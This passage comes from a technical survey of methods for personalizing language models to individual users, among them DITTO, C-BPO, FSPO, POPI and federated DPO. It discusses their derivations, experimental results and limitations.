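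If a user's type stays unknown when the model is in use, one policy has to serve everybody. Chidambaram and colleagues build one by repeatedly retraining with more weight on whichever type currently falls furthest short of its own best policy. Compared with ordinary DPO, this cut the largest shortfall from 3.2 to 1.7 in the polling experiment and from 4.1 to 3.4 in the personality experiment. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the optimal policy eventually, but that any direct loss guaranteed to learn it must use data inefficiently.

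## One adapter per user from a few writing samples: DITTO

P-DPO and EM-DPO learn from choices between answers that a model wrote. If neither answer sounds like the user, her choice gives little information about how she would write. DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), introduced by Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, instead learns from demonstrations, which are texts that she wrote or edited, such as old emails. It trains a private adapter on fewer than ten demonstrations, with no data from other users.

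Seven emails from a user are far too few for ordinary preference training, which also needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DITTO creates these pairs by having the language model answer the same prompts and labeling the user's text as preferred every time, without asking the user to compare the two. This only works if the user would prefer their own text to the model's, which is more likely for some models and users than for others.

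### How seven texts become thousands of pairs

Training changes only the adapter's weights. It begins with brief supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the user's texts given the prompts they answer. Shaikh and colleagues stop this stage before the model can memorize the texts. The resulting model, checkpoint 0, writes several answers to each of the user's prompts. DITTO pairs each answer with the user's text for that prompt and treats the user's text as preferred. A few training steps on these pairs with the DPO loss produce checkpoint 1, which answers the prompts again to create new pairs.

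Every training batch mixes three kinds of pair. Online pairs (70%) rank the user's text above an answer from the current checkpoint. Replay pairs (20%) rank it above an answer from an earlier checkpoint, so training keeps correcting old faults that the latest answers no longer show. Inter-model pairs (10%) leave out the user's text and rank a later checkpoint's answer above an earlier one's. Without them, training would lower the probability of everything except the user's few texts, which encourages memorization. Inter-model pairs lower the probability of the oldest answers the most.

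Suppose a user supplies seven texts and the settings are those of the main experiments: ten answers per prompt, new answers every ten training steps, and forty steps in all. Checkpoint 0 writes 70 answers, which makes 70 pairs with the user's texts. Three later checkpoints do the same, for a total of 280 answers and 280 pairs in which the user's text is preferred. There are more inter-model pairs, which match answers from two different checkpoints. Ten answers from each checkpoint form 100 pairs per prompt, or 700 for seven prompts. Four checkpoints can be paired in six ways, which makes 4,200 inter-model pairs.

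Seven texts yield 4,480 possible pairs, though everything the pairs contain about this user still comes from those seven texts. Training draws about 960 of the pairs, in forty batches of roughly 24. Once earlier checkpoints exist, a typical batch holds about 17 online pairs, five replay pairs and two inter-model pairs.

DITTO keeps the reference model fixed throughout, so the KL penalty always pulls toward the same starting point. (The description in the text implies that this is the model after supervised tuning, while the pseudocode uses the symbol for the model before it.)

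### The argument from imitation learning

Imitation learning means learning to act like an expert from examples of the expert's actions. Shaikh and colleagues derive DITTO as an online version, in which the learner's own attempts become part of the data.

The derivation assumes that the user's texts come from a policy that has the highest possible expected reward under her own tastes. No other policy can then do better on average, so any answer sampled from another policy can serve as the losing side of a comparison. This leaves two linked problems, which are to fit a reward that favors the winning side of each comparison, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and to find the policy that maximizes this reward minus the KL penalty. Whenever the policy changes, its answers change, and the reward has to be refitted to tell them apart from the user's texts.

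As in ordinary DPO, replacing the reward with the implicit reward merges the two problems into one. The merged problem is to minimize the DPO loss on pairs that the policy itself keeps generating, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

The assumption is about averages, but the loss compares individual pairs. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a policy can be better on average without winning every comparison. They note that the pairwise loss is an upper bound on the loss for the averages, so reducing it lowers that bound. Using inter-model pairs also assumes that each checkpoint improves on the last, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

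A lemma then gives a condition under which the model exceeds its demonstrator. Let J(π) be the policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty, q the policy with the highest J, π̂ the policy that DITTO learns, and R the average reward of the user's texts. The learned policy earns more reward than those texts if

J(q) − R > β · KL(π̂ ‖ q) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π₀)

Roughly, the best policy must score higher than the user's texts even after subtracting its penalty, and the learned policy must be closer to the best policy than to the reference model.

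This result is weaker than it looks because its condition restates its conclusion. For any policy, J(π̂) equals J(q) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ q), and substituting this into the condition gives the statement that π̂ earns more than R. The condition doesn't involve the number of texts or the training procedure, so the result can't show that DITTO will ever satisfy it.

The lemma also conflicts with the assumption behind the pairs. A model can exceed the user's texts only if they earn less than the highest possible reward, meaning that she writes less well than she would like to. In that case, some of the answers that DITTO marks as worse may be better.

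### Results against the baselines of 2024

The main test used 20 authors, ten from a collection of student emails and blog posts on controversial topics and ten from a collection of news articles. For each author, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on seven texts. GPT-4 then read a text by the author and chose which of two generated texts resembled it more. To check GPT-4's judgment, they gave it pairs of human texts on the same topic, only one by the right author, and it picked correctly 82% of the time.

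In a user study, 16 people also judged texts for themselves. Each participant chose four email tasks and wrote two demonstrations for each of two of them, with a GPT-4 draft to edit or ignore. One participant replaced a polite draft about the film *Inception* with an email headed "WTF even happens in Tenet?" The participants then made 320 blind comparisons of emails written for the other two tasks.

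| Method | Emails and blogs | News | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4 with the user's texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| Mistral with the user's texts in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | not tested |
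| GPT-4 given only the task | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| Mistral given only the task | 27.3% | 18.1% | not tested |

Each figure is a method's average win rate against all the others in its column. DITTO's overall average of 77% on the 20 authors therefore includes easy wins over models that had no information about the author. Its lead over GPT-4 with examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) was not statistically significant on emails and blogs. SPIN also ranks supplied texts above the model's own outputs, but it was designed for thousands of examples and updates its reference model during training.

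In the user study, each method took part in 128 comparisons. DITTO won 88, supervised tuning 71 and few-shot GPT-4 66. These results are more persuasive than the GPT-4 verdicts because the participants were judging emails written for them. However, the 16 participants were recruited on Twitter and many were PhD students, so the sample is narrow. In smaller tests, most of the gain came from the first three demonstrations, and for one user, four demonstrations did better than hundreds of labeled pairs.

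Shaikh and colleagues also changed or removed parts of the method one at a time, testing on emails and blogs. The full version won 70.1% of comparisons. Updating the reference model at each round caused the largest drop, to 45.8%, probably because the penalty then measures only the distance from the latest reference, which lets the policy drift further from its starting point. Sampling all the model's answers at the start, instead of during training, gave 57.3%. Dropping replay pairs gave 63.6%, and dropping inter-model pairs gave 68.1%. The inter-model pairs contribute the least and rest on the weakest assumption, that later checkpoints are better than earlier ones. The model did slightly worse after two rounds than after one, so this isn't always true.

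An adapter trained on someone's emails can also affect the model's performance on unrelated tasks. On a set of programming problems, one author's adapter cut the share solved from 31% to 13%, and the adapted models often refused with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Using the original model to decide which requests should use the adapter restored the share to 31%.

### How prompting has caught up

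GPT-4 and Mistral 7B both date from 2023, so DITTO's lead over prompting may not hold against newer models. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this on the same two collections in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*. Cho had also worked on DITTO.

With an author's texts in its prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO in 74% of comparisons on emails and essays and in 86.5% on news. GPT-4o beat it in 42.5% and 76.5%. The paper reporting these results also proposes TICL, which moves DITTO's loop into the prompt. The model writes an answer, compares it with the user's text and explains the difference. TICL then adds the failed answer and its explanation to the prompt. This raised Claude's win rates to 79.5% and 91.5%.

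The comparison is between a large prompted model and a small one with an adapter, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the adapter. GPT-4o was the judge, and Cho and colleagues kept only the authors whose style it recognized most reliably. On news, Claude beat DITTO 54% of the time without seeing any examples, but Cho and colleagues suspect that some of the articles were in Claude's training data. The cleaner email results suggest that a good prompt for a much larger model is now a better choice than a private adapter on a 7-billion-weight model.

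Prompting still has clear limits. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and other models five texts each by 400 ordinary writers. A classifier then judged whether each imitation and a real text had the same author. It found a match for about 95% to 97% of news articles and emails, 50% to 66% of forum posts and only 17% to 21% of blog posts. The news figure overstates how well the models imitated style, since they reached 93% with no examples, mostly by writing about the right subject. Going from two examples to ten changed little. Similarly, performance in *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) peaked at five excerpts per author, although the experiment went up to 20.

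*PersonalBench* (2026) found a larger gap with a measure of how likely two texts are to share an author. Outputs from four prompting methods scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against the target author's real writing, while texts by two different people scored 0.626. Prompting made the outputs for different authors differ from one another, but they all still read more like a language model's writing than like any of the people's.

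Fine-tuning can close that gap when there is enough text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained writers and models to imitate 50 well-known authors, then had readers compare the results blind. Readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human imitations to those from prompted models, and their odds of choosing the model's text for style were 0.16 times those of choosing the human's. Fine-tuning GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors raised that ratio to 8.16. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

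Few users have written several novels, however. In a similar experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) had only about five abstracts per author, and its fine-tuned baseline was a single adapter shared by all authors. None of these studies trains a DITTO adapter on a large current model and compares it with prompting the same model, so it remains unclear whether seven texts are more useful for training or as examples in the prompt.

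### When the user's text is not the better one

The assumption that the user's text is always preferred was fairly safe for Mistral 7B. Cho and colleagues' judge preferred DITTO's output to the author's real text 25% of the time on emails and essays and 10% on news. These outputs came from the finished adapter, and the earlier checkpoints that supply many of the rejected answers were presumably worse.

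The assumption that the author's text is always better weakens as the model improves. Claude 3 Sonnet with TICL beat the author's own text 54.5% of the time on emails and essays and 57% on news, so by this judge's preferences, a label that always favors the author would be wrong about half the time. If two texts are equally good, the Bradley-Terry gap between them should be zero, but training on DITTO's labels keeps widening it. The same thing can happen late in training, once the adapter has learned the user's style. Shaikh and colleagues found that performance fell after more than six rounds and blamed overfitting, but wrong labels would have the same effect.

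Text can also resemble a user's writing more closely without being better. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, college-educated general readers saw no difference in style between prompted models and trained human imitators, but they preferred the models' writing for quality. The human writers were imitating someone else, so this doesn't show that people prefer a model's text to their own. Still, someone who writes in a second language might want help because she dislikes how her emails read. DITTO would train the model to produce her awkward phrases instead of its own fluent ones.

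TICL partly addresses this problem by having the model check whether an answer is as good as the user's text, and discarding it if so, before using it as a bad example. DITTO could apply the same filter before forming pairs, although a model's rating of its own writing is hardly neutral. Asking the user to confirm a few pairs would be more reliable but would require some of the effort that DITTO saves them.

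### Other people's texts as the rejected answers

The rejected texts can also come from other people, which avoids assuming that the model writes badly. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats everything the target user wrote as liked and a random sample of other users' writing as disliked, then trains a private adapter on both. The method, C-BPO, doesn't need paired texts, so the liked and disliked texts can answer different prompts.

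Each text has an implicit reward r, and the threshold δ is halfway between the average implicit rewards of the liked and disliked texts. The loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a liked text and −log σ(δ − r) for a disliked one, which pushes rewards above δ for the user's texts and below δ for everyone else's.

Used as it stands, this loss punishes the model for things that all competent writers do. A good headline by another journalist is still a good headline. Ma and colleagues borrow a correction from positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of statistics for data in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest are a mixture. They suppose that a share α of other people's writing would suit the target user too. The average "disliked" loss on other people's texts is then α times the loss on suitable texts plus (1 − α) times the loss on unsuitable ones. The user's own texts stand in for the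 suitable ones, which gives

loss = L(own, liked) + max( 0, L(others, disliked) − α · L(own, disliked) ) / (1 − α)

where each L is an average over the texts named. The max keeps the corrected term from going negative, which can happen with little data and leads to overfitting.

To estimate α, they train a classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's. If its average score is 0.8 on the user's held-out texts and 0.2 on other people's, then α is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A user whose writing resembles everyone else's gets a higher α and a stronger correction.

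Ma and colleagues tested C-BPO on five tasks, including headlines, product reviews and abstracts, and measured word overlap with what the user actually wrote. These are their scores for overlap in single words (ROUGE-1), with Mistral 7B:

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised private adapter (OPPU) | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
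| Uncorrected liked/disliked loss (BCO) | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| DPO against the model's own answers (CoPE) | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

The uncorrected loss did worse than using no disliked texts at all, so the correction matters. C-BPO beat CoPE, the method in the table most similar to DITTO, by only 0.006 to 0.020. Word overlap is also a crude measure of personal style, and no user judged the outputs. The target users' histories averaged about 260 to 1,300 entries, depending on the task, so the results don't show how C-BPO would perform with seven texts. With less than half of each user's history, adding more of other people's writing made C-BPO perform worse.

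C-BPO has two further weaknesses. It applies a single threshold δ to implicit rewards on different prompts, but these aren't directly comparable because each omits a Z term that depends on its prompt, and the correction doesn't fix this. It also needs other users' raw texts in one place, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this rules it out where privacy requirements forbid collecting them.

### Adapters that rewrite instead of write

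Some users want to write the text themselves, let a model tidy it up and then get their own voice back. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, trains a private adapter for that last step. The system, InMyStyle, takes paragraphs from the user's documents and has three small language models paraphrase each one into typical machine prose. The adapter learns to turn the machine version back into the original. Training is supervised, with no preference loss or rejected answers, and everything runs on the user's own computer.

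The single test user was a scientist with 487 usable paragraphs from about 36 papers. The rewritten paragraphs lost many stock phrases of machine prose. Five model judges rated how AI-written the paragraphs seemed on a ten-point scale, giving the rewrites 5.34, the machine versions 6.85 and the human originals 3.47. The rewrites did not move measurably closer to the scientist's own style. A classifier trained to separate the scientist's paragraphs from machine paraphrases gave them a probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's, barely above chance, and models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights scored about the same. Chakravorty did not compare the results with a prompted or unadapted model, so the adapter may have contributed little even to the removal of stock phrases.

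Each training example already contains a preferred text and a worse one with the same content. A DPO step could use the original paragraph as the chosen answer and the machine version as the rejected one, which would penalize the adapter for returning its input unchanged, though Chakravorty did not try this.

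## One model that reads a user's past choices: FSPO

DITTO trains new weights for every user, whereas *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model for everyone and personalizes it through the prompt. The prompt starts with a few pairs of answers that the user has already judged and ends with her new question. A new user has to supply only a few choices, and the model needs no adapter, learned vector or training run for her.

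Any chat model makes some use of a prompt that contains a user's past choices. Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) trains a model to use those choices better, on examples from many users whose next choice is also in the training data.

### Each user as a training task

Suppose a user chose a museum trip with the kids over a bar crawl for the weekend, and then asks for a plan for a five-day trip to Mexico. One answer proposes family activities on the Riviera Maya, and the other Cancún's nightlife. Anyone who had seen her weekend choice could guess that she would prefer the family activities.

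An FSPO training step sets the model this exercise. It picks a user, puts four or eight of her labeled pairs in the prompt, and takes one more of her pairs that the prompt doesn't contain. It then adjusts the shared weights to favor the answer she chose in that held-out pair. When the same user comes up again, the step draws a different handful. Over all users u, training minimizes

E_u [ E_{c, (x, A, B)} [ loss(x, A, B | c) ] ]

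where c is the handful in the prompt and (x, A, B) is the held-out pair, in which she preferred A. The only thing this requires beyond ordinary preference data is a record of who made each choice. Researchers call the approach meta-learning, which means training a system on many small learning problems so that it can solve a new one from little data. Here each user is one such problem.

The loss can be the DPO loss, but Singh and colleagues mostly use a variant called IPO (identity preference optimization). Write s for the whole prompt, with the examples followed by the new question. Then

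h = log( π(A | s) / π₀(A | s) ) − log( π(B | s) / π₀(B | s) )

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

The quantity h measures, on a log scale, how much more the trained policy favors A over B than the reference model does. The DPO loss keeps falling as this gap widens, so a single click can push the gap up without limit. IPO instead sets a target of 1/(2β) for the gap and penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the ratio of A's probability to B's should end up about 148 times what it is under the reference model.

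IPO also shifts the policy less than DPO does when labels conflict. If a share p of the labels on a pair favor A, the loss is smallest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β). For the ten users who split seven to three, with β = 0.5 and equal odds under the reference model, that gives h = 0.4 and odds of about 1.5 to 1 for A, compared with 5.4 to 1 under DPO's best policy.

### A reward function but no reward model

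FSPO is a direct method, but Singh and colleagues describe it as learning to infer a reward function for each user. They mean the implicit reward, β log( π(y | s) / π₀(y | s) ). Because s includes the user's examples, the reward function depends on them, and the same answer to the same question can score high for one user and low for another. Training improves how the model infers these scores from the examples.

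Like any implicit reward, this one can rank existing texts. On PRISM, the collection of real people's choices that Li and colleagues used for P-DPO, FSPO ranked 82.8% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 61.7% for IPO trained on everyone's choices together. That is a large gap for data from real people, but Singh and colleagues report it in only a few lines, without sample sizes. They didn't evaluate any text written for those participants because the PRISM surveys give too little detail about each person to judge whether a text suits them.

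Eight choices between two answers carry at most eight bits, enough to distinguish 256 kinds of user. Singh and colleagues chose this narrow format because they expected it to help a model trained on invented users generalize to real ones. The eight-bit limit applies only to the choices, and the questions in the examples can also reveal information about the user.

### Describing the user before answering

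Optionally, the model can first write a description of the user from her labeled pairs, then answer using both the pairs and the description. Singh and colleagues call this user description rationalization (RAT). To train it, they have the model write descriptions of an invented user, treat the one closer in meaning to the user's true description as preferred, and apply the same loss as before. This requires a true description of every training user, which real users usually lack.

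One example is a 53-year-old North American woman who writes a popular travel blog, is curious about living in a van and likes shows with dark humor. From her choices, the model described her as a thoughtful, nature-loving person who values human connection over technology and possessions. When she asked about volunteering, it suggested community gardens, nature reserves and animal shelters. Singh and colleagues consider the description a good match. It is plausible, but it leaves out her age and her blog and would fit a great many people.

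### More than a million invented choices

Singh and colleagues found no public dataset of real choices that was large and varied enough, so they used language models to generate 1.38 million preferences, including the test sets. They borrowed this strategy from robotics, where a robot trained in enough varied simulations often works in the real world.

The data cover three domains. In Reviews, users want film, television or book reviews that are positive or negative, concise or verbose. In ELIX ("Explain Like I'm X"), users want explanations suited to their education. The easy version has five education levels, and the hard version has 550 users with varied expertise. In Roleplay, 1,500 personas, each built up from an age, a gender and a location, ask everyday questions.

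A model that answers the same question ten times tends to repeat itself. Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, and the average similarity between its answers was 0.94 even with the sampling randomness turned up, on a scale where 1 means the same content. They therefore had a model list different viewpoints first and then write an answer from each. If the question is how to learn to cook, one answer might recommend a video, another a recipe book and a third a class. Listing viewpoints first cut the similarity to 0.78, and using several different models cut it to 0.71.

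The labels could also be inconsistent. GPT-4o chose between answers on behalf of each persona, and for a persona with no stated diet, it might prefer vegan cake recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. To fix this, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o pick an answer at random whenever a description didn't settle the choice, then add a sentence to the description that would lead a later judge to the same pick. For example, one persona began as a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals. After a pair about careers in digital marketing, GPT-4o added that she prefers hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities. GPT-4o then relabeled all of each persona's pairs using the completed description. It judged each pair in both orders, and Singh and colleagues dropped the pairs where its choice changed.

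They measured the effect as the entropy of the labels, which is zero when repeated judgments always agree and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when they split evenly. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) Entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single pair, that would be a change from a 66–34 split to about 97–3.

This shows that GPT-4o's choices are consistent when the description is full enough. Real people are less consistent, and no one has written down the reason for each of their choices. Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks guard against stereotypes, since a persona can end up with tastes that GPT-4o would not have guessed from her age and home. But FSPO works only if some of a user's choices predict others, and a random preference about cake predicts nothing about travel unless the added sentence is general enough to cover both.

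In *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026) object that synthetic data may miss real users' subtler preferences in style, tone and context. Singh and colleagues recommend synthetic data mainly as a starting point for a new product; developers can then add real users' choices as they arrive.

### How much of the 82.6% is personal

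The main test uses Roleplay, with users and questions that the model had not seen in training. GPT-4o reads the persona and picks the better of two answers, one from the method under test and one from Llama 3.2 3B as released.

| Method | Win rate over the released model |
|---|---|
| Released model (by definition) | 50.0% |
| Supervised tuning with the user's pairs in the prompt | 62.8% |
| Released model with the user's pairs in the prompt | 63.2% |
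| Variational preference learning | 67.3% |
| IPO on everyone's choices, no user information | 72.4% |
| FSPO with the DPO loss | 81.3% |
| FSPO with the IPO loss | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Released model told the true persona | 90.9% |

FSPO scores 32.6 points above 50%. IPO without any information about the user scores 22.4 points above it, more than two thirds of FSPO's gain. This version of IPO also beats three methods that use the person's choices, including variational preference learning, which compresses those choices into a vector that a reward model takes as input. The likely reason is that the training answers came partly from much larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, and learning from them would make a 3-billion-weight model write better for everyone.

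Singh and colleagues did not compare FSPO with pooled IPO directly. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the table implies that FSPO would beat pooled IPO about 64% of the time, or 78% with the written description. These gains from personalization are clear, but much smaller than the headline figures.

Singh and colleagues take the near tie in the last two rows as a sign that FSPO has effectively recovered the true description. However, the model given the true persona was the released one, with no training on their data, while FSPO benefited from both the personal examples and better general writing. FSPO could therefore match it with a less accurate idea of who the user is, and the travel blogger's description suggests that it did. A model trained with IPO on the same data and given the true persona would have been a fairer upper bound.

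The released model with examples in its prompt does better in the other domains, but still trails FSPO. On the easy version of ELIX, it won 92.4% of comparisons and FSPO won 97.8%. On the hard version, it won 81.4% and FSPO won 91.8%. On Reviews, with eight examples, it won 69.1%, FSPO won 80.4%, and FSPO with a written description won 92.3%. Singh and colleagues don't report results for pooled IPO in either domain.

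Matching a persona doesn't guarantee a good answer, either. One sample in the FSPO paper was supposed to be a long negative review of *The Dark Knight*, for a user who likes such reviews. It suits the user's taste but reviews the sequel instead.

### Fifty people and eleven questions

Singh and colleagues also tested the Roleplay model on 50 paid participants recruited through the site Prolific. Each participant first judged pairs of answers to nine questions, which supplied the examples for the prompt. They then chose between an FSPO answer and a baseline answer to each of 11 new questions. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the released model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model that had supervised training on the varied answers from the dataset. The result is far from chance, even allowing for the significance test's treatment of each participant's answers as independent.

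Tests with real users are rare, which makes this study valuable, but it has no pooled IPO baseline. The participants preferred FSPO to the released model slightly less often than GPT-4o preferred pooled IPO to the same model in the simulation. If they had liked pooled IPO as much as GPT-4o did, using their own choices would have added nothing. PRISM-X gives some reason to worry about this, since about three quarters of P-DPO's improvement there came from pooled training. A simple check would be to answer some questions using another participant's choices and see whether the win rate drops.

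The controls also narrow the result. Singh and colleagues told the released model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO does, and matched the number of viewpoints in the two answers. This keeps an answer from winning just because it is longer or tidier, but it also removes length and format from the test, two of the things people most obviously disagree about.

The questions were mostly requests for recommendations, such as what to do at the weekend, which podcast to try or which hobby to take up. Singh and colleagues avoided political and moral questions because a model that adapts to a user's values might reinforce biases. Recommendations suit the method because an answer can please someone just by naming the right activity. The study provides little evidence on whether eight or nine choices would help a model explain a disease, edit a letter or give advice on a family quarrel.

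### Reading the labels or only the topics

A model can lower its training loss without using the user's choices. Some Roleplay questions are specific to particular groups, such as questions about retirement from older people, so the model could infer a user's age from the questions in the prompt alone. Something similar could happen in the human study, because Singh and colleagues selected the questions by participants' age group, gender and continent.

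Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested for this in reward models that read a user's labeled pairs in the prompt. When they reversed the labels, so that the examples described someone with the opposite tastes, only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The models did use the examples. On one dataset, adding them raised accuracy on the training pairs from 48% to 97%. But accuracy on new pairs was only 53%, so the models had probably learned some shortcut, such as recognizing earlier questions.

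These were small models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues did not test FSPO. The Reviews results suggest that FSPO uses the labels at least some of the time. In that domain, one user prefers positive reviews and another prefers negative reviews of the same films, so only their choices can distinguish them. The doubt remains for Roleplay, the domain used in the human study. Reversing the labels would settle the question, but Singh and colleagues don't report that test.

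Wang and colleagues propose a remedy short of full training. Before scoring new answers, their reward model uses each labeled pair to make a small update to some of its weights, in a single pass. With this change, reversing the labels altered 78% of the correct predictions.

### Other ways to put the user in the prompt

Three related methods also train models shared by all users and put information about each user in the prompt. They differ from FSPO mainly in what the prompt contains and which model is trained.

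| Method | What the prompt carries | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| FSPO | Four or eight labeled pairs, optionally with a description that the model writes | One answering model |
| Persona tailoring | A one-sentence persona, which the user can write | One answering model |
| Preference Pretrained Transformer | All the pairs the user has judged so far | One answering model |
| POPI | A summary that a second model writes from the user's pairs or profile | The summary writer and, optionally, the answering model |

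Models can be trained to tailor answers to personas without user IDs. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) start from ordinary preference pairs and use Llama 3.1 405B to infer what sort of person would prefer each answer. For example, in response to a question about whether brownies would be all right for a school cake drive, the chosen answer just says yes, which suits someone who values simplicity, while the rejected answer adds a note about packaging, which suits someone practical. Given the personas from the 405B model, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama with DPO, putting the persona for the chosen answer in the prompt.

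They left out the other half of the personas. A practical person may prefer the packaging note to a bare yes, but that doesn't make it a good answer for her, and training on rejected answers as winners helped little. As a result, the same answer wins whether or not the model reads the persona, so the loss doesn't penalize a model for ignoring it. Training on FSPO's data does penalize this, because users with different examples choose different answers.

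Persona tailoring still helped when Balepur and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO training, where the model received the same persona only when answering. Across ten test conditions, a judging model rated the persona-trained answers more personal 43% of the time and less personal 29%, with ties in the rest. The gains were larger for the personas behind rejected answers, which describe less common needs, but ordinary DPO did better for the common personas on one dialogue dataset. Ten computer science students who wrote their own personas also rated the persona-trained answers as more personal. The model sometimes followed personas too closely. When it was told that the user was a liar who wanted to mislead others and asked whether global warming is increasing every year, it answered that the rate of warming had fallen in recent years.

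The Preference Pretrained Transformer is the method closest to FSPO and came out earlier. In *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) train a policy with the DPO loss on pairs from one group of users at a time, putting that group's earlier choices in the prompt. For a new user, the model offers two answers to each question and adds her pick to the prompt, so its guesses about her preferences can improve as the conversation goes on.

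Their derivation reveals a limitation that FSPO shares. Ideally, the model would choose which two answers to show a user partly based on what her choice would reveal about her. This is hard to optimize because the history would then depend on the policy being trained, so Lau and colleagues instead use a history in which the reference model wrote the answers. As a result, the model learns to interpret choices but not to select pairs of answers that would make those choices informative.

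The only test was a toy problem in which a small transformer picks one of four actions instead of writing text. Each of three user groups ranks the actions in one fixed order, so a few comparisons are enough to tell the groups apart. Over 15 turns, the model scored higher than a baseline that blends three separately trained models, including for users with mixed tastes. The test questions came from the training set.

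*POPI* replaces the raw pairs with a short summary. Singh and colleagues train their description to resemble a true persona. POPI instead uses reinforcement learning to favor the summaries that give the answering model the lowest DPO loss, so it needs neither a true persona nor a separate reward model. The answering model stays frozen during this stage and can then be trained on the same loss. A penalty for straying from the original summary writer also made the summaries shorter, at about 200 tokens on Roleplay compared with about 3,000 for the raw pairs.

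On FSPO's own Roleplay data, with the same 3-billion-weight Llama and GPT-4o as judge, POPI won 70.1% of comparisons with the released model. A baseline that trains on the raw pairs with the DPO loss, as FSPO does, won 38.7%, far below the 81.3% that Singh and colleagues report for FSPO with DPO. The baseline had 20,000 training samples and FSPO had 362,000 for training and development, but Singh and colleagues still reached 70.1% with a tenth of their data. The two papers' results also differ before any training. With eight labeled pairs in the prompt, the released model won 63.2% in Singh and colleagues' test and 35.3% in POPI's. The prompt wording or the evaluation must therefore differ, and that difference may explain part of POPI's lead over FSPO.

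Another advantage of a written summary is that other models can read it. POPI's summaries improved the answers of all eight other models tested on ELIX and on Reviews, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. On Roleplay the average win rate was only 52.6%, and Claude 4 Sonnet did worse with the summaries (37.6%) than with no information at all. Larger models sometimes did not need the summaries. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 had a win rate of 79.4% with the raw pairs and 70.9% with the summaries. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) pursue the same idea in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*. Their 8-billion-weight summary writer did better than much larger open models across nine benchmarks, and its summaries also worked with other models and tasks.

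## Training with each user's data kept on the user's device: federated DPO

P-DPO and FSPO learn from many people at once, so whoever trains them has to gather everyone's choices in one place and record who made each one. Some users won't agree to that, and privacy law often stops hospitals and companies from sharing their records. Federated learning trains a shared model while the preference pairs stay on the devices that hold them.

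The standard procedure is federated averaging. A server sends its current model to a group of clients, which can be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client takes a few training steps on its own data and sends back the change in the weights. The server adds the average change to its model, and the next round begins. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) analyzes FedDPO, in which the clients train with the DPO loss.

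### Why more rounds do not settle a disagreement

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and two clients. Client A's loss is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Client B's loss is 3(θ + 1)²/2, which is lowest at −1 and rises three times as fast. The average of the two losses is lowest at −0.5, and federated averaging reaches that point if each client takes one small step per round. If each client takes ten steps of size 0.1, the shared weight settles at about −0.2. In ten steps, both clients get most of the way to their own optimum, so the greater steepness of B's loss has little effect on the average. With ten steps of size 0.01, θ settles at about −0.47, but each round makes much less progress.

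Jiang measures the disagreement with the gradient diversity κ², the average squared distance between one client's gradient and the mean gradient of all clients. At −0.5, A's gradient is −1.5 and B's is 1.5. They average to 0, but κ² is 2.25.

Suppose S clients take E steps of size η in each of R rounds. Jiang proves that the squared gradient of the average loss, itself averaged over the rounds, is at most

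2D/(ηER) + 8Mηζ²/S + 16M²η²Eκ² + 16M²η²E²ζ²/S

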